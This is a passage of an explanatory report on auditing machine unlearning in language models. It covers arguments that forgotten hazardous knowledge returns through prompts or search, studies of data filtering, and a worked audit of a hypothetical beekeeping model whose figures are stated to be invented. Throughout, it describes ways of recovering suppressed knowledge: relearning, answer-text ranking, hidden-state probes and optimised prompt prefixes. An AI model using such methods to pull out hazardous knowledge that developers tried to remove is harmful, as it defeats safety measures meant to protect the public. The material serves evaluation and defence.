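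Suppose a developer could delete a concept perfectly. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this still wouldn't stop a model from using it. Their example is an animal. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger". The model needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it needs "cat" for cats, so all of these stay. A user then writes in the prompt that a certain word means a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

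$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, and $\hat{X}$ the material it was meant to forget. Nothing here depends on sloppy unlearning. A model that had never read about tigers would follow the definition just as well, and no unlearning method can do better than that.

The paper reports no experiments, and the strength of its argument depends on how much of the answer the user has to supply. For "tiger", the user supplies one short definition. For the midwinter varroa treatment, the user may not have to supply anything, if the model kept the premises. For the dose on a product label, the user would have to supply the dose itself. Removal is therefore most useful for facts that nobody can derive.

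The main reply is that removal hinders people who lack the material or don't know what to look for. The user in Shumailov and colleagues' example already knows what a tiger is, and in *Deep Ignorance* the experimenters chose and supplied the abstracts that the filtered models needed. How much removal hinders people depends on the subject. Li and colleagues say that some of the areas WMDP covers consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. If that knowledge is removed from a model, such a person can still find it with a search or two.

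A model with a search tool can do the searching itself, which weakens the reply. Shumailov and colleagues treat evidence that a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, so their argument already applies to such models, and the user no longer has to supply the definition. Unlearning may still make the task somewhat harder. A model that knows nothing about a subject could choose poor search terms or trust a bad source, and some material isn't online. It's unclear whether this would slow a capable model down much, and neither study tested it.

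To test where the unlearned beekeeping model gets its answers, an auditor could give it a search tool that reaches only a fixed collection of documents, and run it with and without varroa manuals in the collection. If the model gives the treatment schedule only when the manuals are included, it got the schedule from them. If it gives the schedule without them, it either stored the schedule or worked it out. Running the original and reference models on the same collections would show whether unlearning made the search harder.

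Deletion does not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt, but suppression can. A block triggered by a subject's vocabulary may work wherever the text comes from, which is probably why adding Circuit Breakers stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstract. Shumailov and colleagues recommend filters that screen requests and replies. They concede that filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and because a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

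### What each kind of release requires

With a closed model, an outside auditor usually sees only what the company's filters let through. If a filter blocks a reply, the auditor can't tell whether the model still has the knowledge. The company therefore needs to switch the filters off for a test of unlearning, but should leave them on for a test of whether users can get the information. With an open-weight model, only the test without filters matters, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

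| Test | Closed model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in several forms and languages, with and without the concept's name | Yes, with filters on and off | Yes |
| Missing material supplied in the prompt or through search | Yes, mainly to test the filters | Yes, to estimate the remaining cost to a user |
| Retraining on some forgotten facts, or on unrelated text | If customers can fine-tune the model | Yes |
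| Quantised versions | If the company serves them | Yes |
| Probes and changes to hidden states | If the company claims deletion, or to prepare for a leak | Yes |

Li and colleagues' own tests fit the first column. They excluded training after unlearning from their threat model because a company can always unlearn again before it serves the model. They ran an automated search for prompts that would elicit hazardous knowledge from Yi-34B. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This result is encouraging about resistance to prompts, but it comes from only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and it doesn't show whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

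An open-weight model has to pass its audit before release because nobody can recall it, whereas a company can repair a closed model if an audit finds a problem after launch. Filtered open-weight models also need an audit before release, since further training restored most of what the filtered protein models lacked.

Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. The CWM report makes this comparison with WMDP scores, and the Beam report makes it with several kinds of evidence. On this view, unlearning does little for a model no more capable than existing open ones, since a malicious user could pick another model. It could matter a good deal for a model well ahead of them. But every open release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one adds little.

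### Testing without spreading the knowledge

An auditor can develop and check nearly all of the tests on a harmless subject. Roland and colleagues used Lisp, a niche programming language, as a stand-in for specialised code with dangerous uses. The stand-in should be something the model learned in pretraining, such as facts about beekeeping parasites, because invented facts from fine-tuning, such as the lives of imaginary authors, may be easier to delete. It should also overlap with neighbouring subjects about as much as the hazardous one does. Success on a stand-in shows that the tests can find hidden knowledge, but the auditor still has to run a smaller set of tests on the real subject to check whether the same unlearning method worked there.

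For hazardous subjects, the form of the question affects safety as well as accuracy. A model can choose a letter or rank four prepared answers without writing anything dangerous, and a probe needs no written answer at all. Free-text questions create hazardous text that somebody has to read and store. The auditor could use these questions only on the stand-in, or limit them to a few people with suitable training.

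WMDP offers a procedure for screening questions. Experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, and the project dropped it at once. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the benchmark against American export controls. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions but published the accuracy on them, which shows how a restricted set can still contribute to public knowledge. Restricting questions also makes it harder for them to end up in a model's training data or for developers to tune a method to them, risks that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out for public benchmarks in general.

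A published audit can give the number of questions, the scores before and after each test, the results for the comparison models and the amount of retraining. It should leave out the questions, the recovered answers and any prompt that worked. The auditor should protect the retrained model as carefully as the answers and delete it once the scoring is finished. Because readers then have to trust the result, a second team with the same restricted access should repeat at least part of the work. By contrast, Kale and Harris released ConceptGuard with its harmful answers, for research use only, and acknowledge that somebody could train a model on those answers. Such a release is easier to defend for fraud and disinformation than it would be for pathogens.

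### What developers claim

Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, but its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that these measures "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". The post presents GRAM, the method with removable modules, as a possible improvement, though Anthropic has not applied it to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. In the GRAM experiments, an unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it.

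Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also tested filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained models from scratch without material that a classifier had marked as harmful information about weapons. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 33%. If the unfiltered model had scored 55% on four-option questions, for example, the filtered one would have scored about 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

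Other developers' safety arguments rest on behaviour or on comparisons. The framework that lists the two virology and protocol tests requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before it is deployed. A model could meet this requirement with all of its hazardous knowledge intact. The Beam report bases its conclusion about biological weapons on the uplift trial and on tests of knowledge, refusals and performance as an agent. It calls the model's added contribution "immaterial" compared with open models.

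The strongest claims about removal come from work on research models. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. His claim is stronger than the paper's results, in which no model withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

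No developer is known to have claimed that it deleted hazardous knowledge from a production model by unlearning. However, the developer documents discussed here are a small sample and don't include the 2026 system cards of the leading commercial models, which could contain such a claim.

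## A worked audit from test results to verdict

Suppose the developer of the beekeeping model releases its weights and claims that nobody who downloads them can recover the unlearned facts about varroa treatments. An auditor tests this claim on two unlearned versions, without yet knowing that unlearning blocked the output in one and cut the link between the mite's name and the facts in the other. For comparison, the developer supplies a reference model trained in the same way but without any text about varroa. Nobody has run this audit, and all the figures for these models are invented.

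The auditor writes 150 four-option questions, each about one detail of a different field trial of a varroa treatment, such as its year or the dose used. These facts are arbitrary and independent of one another, so a model can't work them out as it could the midwinter treatment date. Before running any test, the auditor writes down the claim, the planned tests and the result that would refute the claim, which is a score clearly above the reference model's on any test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice.

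The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original | Blocked output | Cut link | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter choice, mite named | 86 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| Answer-text ranking, mite named | 81 | 57 | 32 | 31 |
| Answer-text ranking, mite described | 80 | 55 | 74 | 30 |
| Probe on true and false statements, mite named | 91 | 86 | 63 | 61 |
| The same probe with random labels | 51 | 49 | 50 | 52 |
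| Letter choice after split-facts relearning | 88 | 79 | 75 | 33 |
| Letter choice on swarming and winter feeding | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

### Reading the table

The letter-choice scores rule out very little. All three models score close to chance when a question names the mite and asks for a letter, so the test can't show which of them still has the facts.

When the auditor ranks the answer texts instead, the blocked model gets 57% right, compared with 31% for the reference model. That difference is much too large to be luck, so the blocked model still has many of the facts, and the claim that they were deleted is false. The cut-link model gets 32%, about the same as the reference model, so this test doesn't rule out any of the explanations for it.

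A test can even seem to find traces of data in a model that was never fine-tuned on it. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on book excerpts, then trained a reference model without 200 of them. Their membership test tries to distinguish those 200 excerpts from others never used in fine-tuning, and scores 0.5 if it can't. The reference model scored 0.257, as if it had kept some trace of the 200 excerpts. The comparison excerpts came from a different group of books, and when Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused excerpts from the same group as the 200, the score moved to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem, and only for one model, but it shows why an auditor should run each test on the reference model before judging any other.

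The next row of the table shows scores on questions that describe the mite instead of naming it. The cut-link model now gets 74% right, so it still has most of the facts and isn't confused by the subject. Either its link from the name to the facts is broken, or the name triggers a block. The blocked model scores about the same as it did when the questions named the mite, so whatever suppresses its answers doesn't depend on the name.

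The probe helps distinguish the two mechanisms. On statements that name the mite, it classifies 86% correctly in the blocked model and 61% in the reference model. The name therefore still brings the answers into the blocked model's hidden states, and the model suppresses them afterwards. In the cut-link model, the probe does hardly better than in the reference model. This could mean that the name no longer retrieves the facts, or that a linear probe can't read them in this model. The auditor trains another probe on statements that describe the mite, and it reaches 84%. A linear probe can evidently read the facts when they are present, so a cut link is the better explanation. With random labels, the probes stay close to 50% in every model, so their accuracy on the real labels doesn't come from facts learned from their own training data.

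For the relearning test, the auditor divides the facts into five groups of 30, trains a copy of each model on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been tested. The two unlearned models reach 79% and 75%, while the reference model reaches 33%. This gap alone is enough to refute the claim of deletion, but it doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms, because retraining can undo either. The last row shows that both unlearned models still know the rest of beekeeping, so general damage can't explain their low scores on varroa.

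### What 150 questions can miss

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that somebody could have asked. If a model would get a share $p$ of all those questions right, its score on $n$ of them has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that guesses among four options, $p$ is 0.25. With 150 questions, the margin is 6.9 percentage points, so any score from about 18% to 32% counts as "at chance". A model that knew 14 of the 150 answers and guessed the rest would average 32%, so it would pass as ignorant about half the time.

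The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Questions | Margin at chance (points) | Share of answers a model could know and still average within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.9 | 9% |
| 600 | 3.5 | 5% |
| 2,400 | 1.7 | 2% |

Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model is harder still, because both scores contain sampling error. For two models with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ that succeed or fail independently, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes

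$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor needs about 875 questions to tell a model at 31% from one at 25%. With 150 questions, the auditor can reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points, which is how far the unlearned model would score above 25% if it knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest.

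Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which reduces the standard error if they tend to get the same questions right. This helps little near chance, because the correct answers of two models that are mostly guessing overlap mainly by luck. Related questions increase the standard error. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. If the beekeeping auditor had asked three questions about each of 50 trials, and the model tended to get all three right or all three wrong, the margin could be as wide as 12 points.

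The simple formula is also unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute. For the blocked model's letter-choice score, this changes the range only from 20–34% to 21–35%. The difference matters more when an auditor asks a few free-text questions and the model gets them all wrong. With 20 questions, the simple formula then gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

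### Giving the reference model the same search

Each relearning score in the table is the highest of 36. The auditor copied Deeb and Roger's search, training the model at six learning rates (the size of each training step) and scoring it after each of six passes through the training facts. Taking the highest score suits a security audit, but luck can inflate it. If the 36 scores were independent, a model that only guesses would have an average best score between 32% and 33%, and a 60% chance of at least one score above the upper limit of the margin. Scores from successive passes resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller.

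The reference model's 33% is therefore not evidence that it knows anything about varroa trials. But if the auditor had tried 36 settings on an unlearned model and only one on the reference, the unlearned model could have seemed to recover seven or eight points of knowledge it didn't have.

Another solution is to choose the settings on some questions and report the score on others. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score, though it says the number of questions in each part matters more. In this audit, that split would leave 30 to 45 questions for the final score, with a margin of 13 to 15 points. Giving the reference model the same search is better with so few questions, but an auditor with a thousand or more can do both.

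The reference model also shows how much a model can learn from the test itself. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved significantly. It couldn't have remembered anything about them, so it must have learned patterns in the questions.

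Prompts can carry answers too. Feng and colleagues considered an attack that searches for 100 tokens to place before every question. They calculated that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the right answers the attack had produced on the WMDP biology questions, which amounted to about 1,430 bits. To test whether a prefix could carry answers, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the biology test itself and used that copy to find a prefix. The prefix raised the accuracy of the original model, which hadn't been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This doesn't prove that the prefix contained answers, because it may have helped the model use biology it already knew.

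### Two misleading results

Suppose the developer also submits a third unlearned version. It scores between 24% and 27% in all the letter-choice and ranking tests on varroa, the probe does no better than chance, and relearning raises its score only to 29%. It also scores 30% on swarming and winter feeding, where the original model scored 84%. Unlearning has damaged the whole model, so its failures are weak evidence about varroa in particular, even though it seems to know less about varroa than the reference model, which never learned about it. The right verdict is inconclusive, at least until the auditor has repaired the model's general abilities with unrelated training and repeated the tests.

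Gulati and Wunder found the same problem in real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on abstracts of scientific papers, then tried seven strengths of an unlearning method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At four of the seven strengths, the average membership score was near 0.5, which many studies would report as successful forgetting. But all four had ruined the models. On the texts to be kept, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million.

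A single trained model must pass every check, because averages over several training runs can hide a failure. At one strength in a later search, the averages over three runs met the standards for selective forgetting and general ability, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

The other misleading result comes from a probe that learns the answers during its own training. If the auditor had split the statements at random instead of by fact, the probe might have classified 88% of them correctly in the cut-link model, and the auditor would have reported a blocked output instead of a cut link.

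The controls would reveal the mistake, because the same probe might score 87% in the reference model and 85% with random labels. Without them, an auditor could accuse a developer of hiding knowledge that the model never had.

### Wording the verdict

NAAIMES's guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so the auditor has to decide how to word the conclusion. A useful verdict states the claim, the access assumed, the effort spent, the largest recovery found and what the auditor didn't test. For the cut-link model, it could read:

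The developer claims that nobody with the weights can recover what this model knew about varroa treatments. With full access to the weights and hidden states, the auditor tested the model on 150 facts about field trials. The tests used letter choice, answer-text ranking, questions with and without the mite's name, linear probes, and retraining with 36 settings. The auditor ran the same tests on a reference model. The claim is false, because questions that described the mite without naming it recovered 88% of the lost accuracy, and retraining on other facts recovered 76%. The evidence suggests that unlearning cut the link from the mite's name to the facts. The auditor did not test other languages, compressed versions of the model, or its ability to work out a treatment schedule.

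Each percentage is the share recovered, measured against the reference model, so 88% means that 44 of the 50 points that unlearning could have removed were recovered. The verdict for the blocked model would differ mainly in the mechanism and the figures. Its largest recovery was 84%, from retraining.

The largest recovery found is only a lower bound on what can be recovered, as *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes about audits with full access to a model. Stating how much effort went into the search lets readers judge how far the true figure might lie above the reported one. An afternoon's search over 36 settings is more likely to have missed a better attack than a search that took a month.

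A negative result needs even more careful wording. Suppose the developer submits an improved version that matches the reference model in every row and scores 34% after relearning, against the reference's 33%. This would not prove that the knowledge has been deleted. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 11 points, so the true difference could be as large as 12 points, or about a fifth of the accuracy that unlearning could have removed. With 600 questions, that upper limit would fall to just over a tenth of that accuracy.

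*SMI* (2026) uses the term "illusory forgetting" for cases where an auditor mistakes a failed attack for successful unlearning. The auditor here has some protection against this, because the same tests found the facts in the two earlier versions. The tests can therefore detect a blocked output and a cut link in a model of this kind, but they might miss facts hidden in some other way. The auditor could fairly report that no test recovered more from the new version than from the reference model, that the tests could have missed up to about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and that they had succeeded on two versions known to hold the facts.

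The verdict should also apply only to the model the auditor tested. Gulati and Wunder tried three families of unlearning methods, and no setting passed all their checks on the dataset where the membership test was valid. They conclude only that those settings failed on small models adapted in one particular way. The beekeeping auditor should be just as cautious about generalizing from a success. If the developer applies the improved method to a larger model or a different parasite, the new model needs its own audit.
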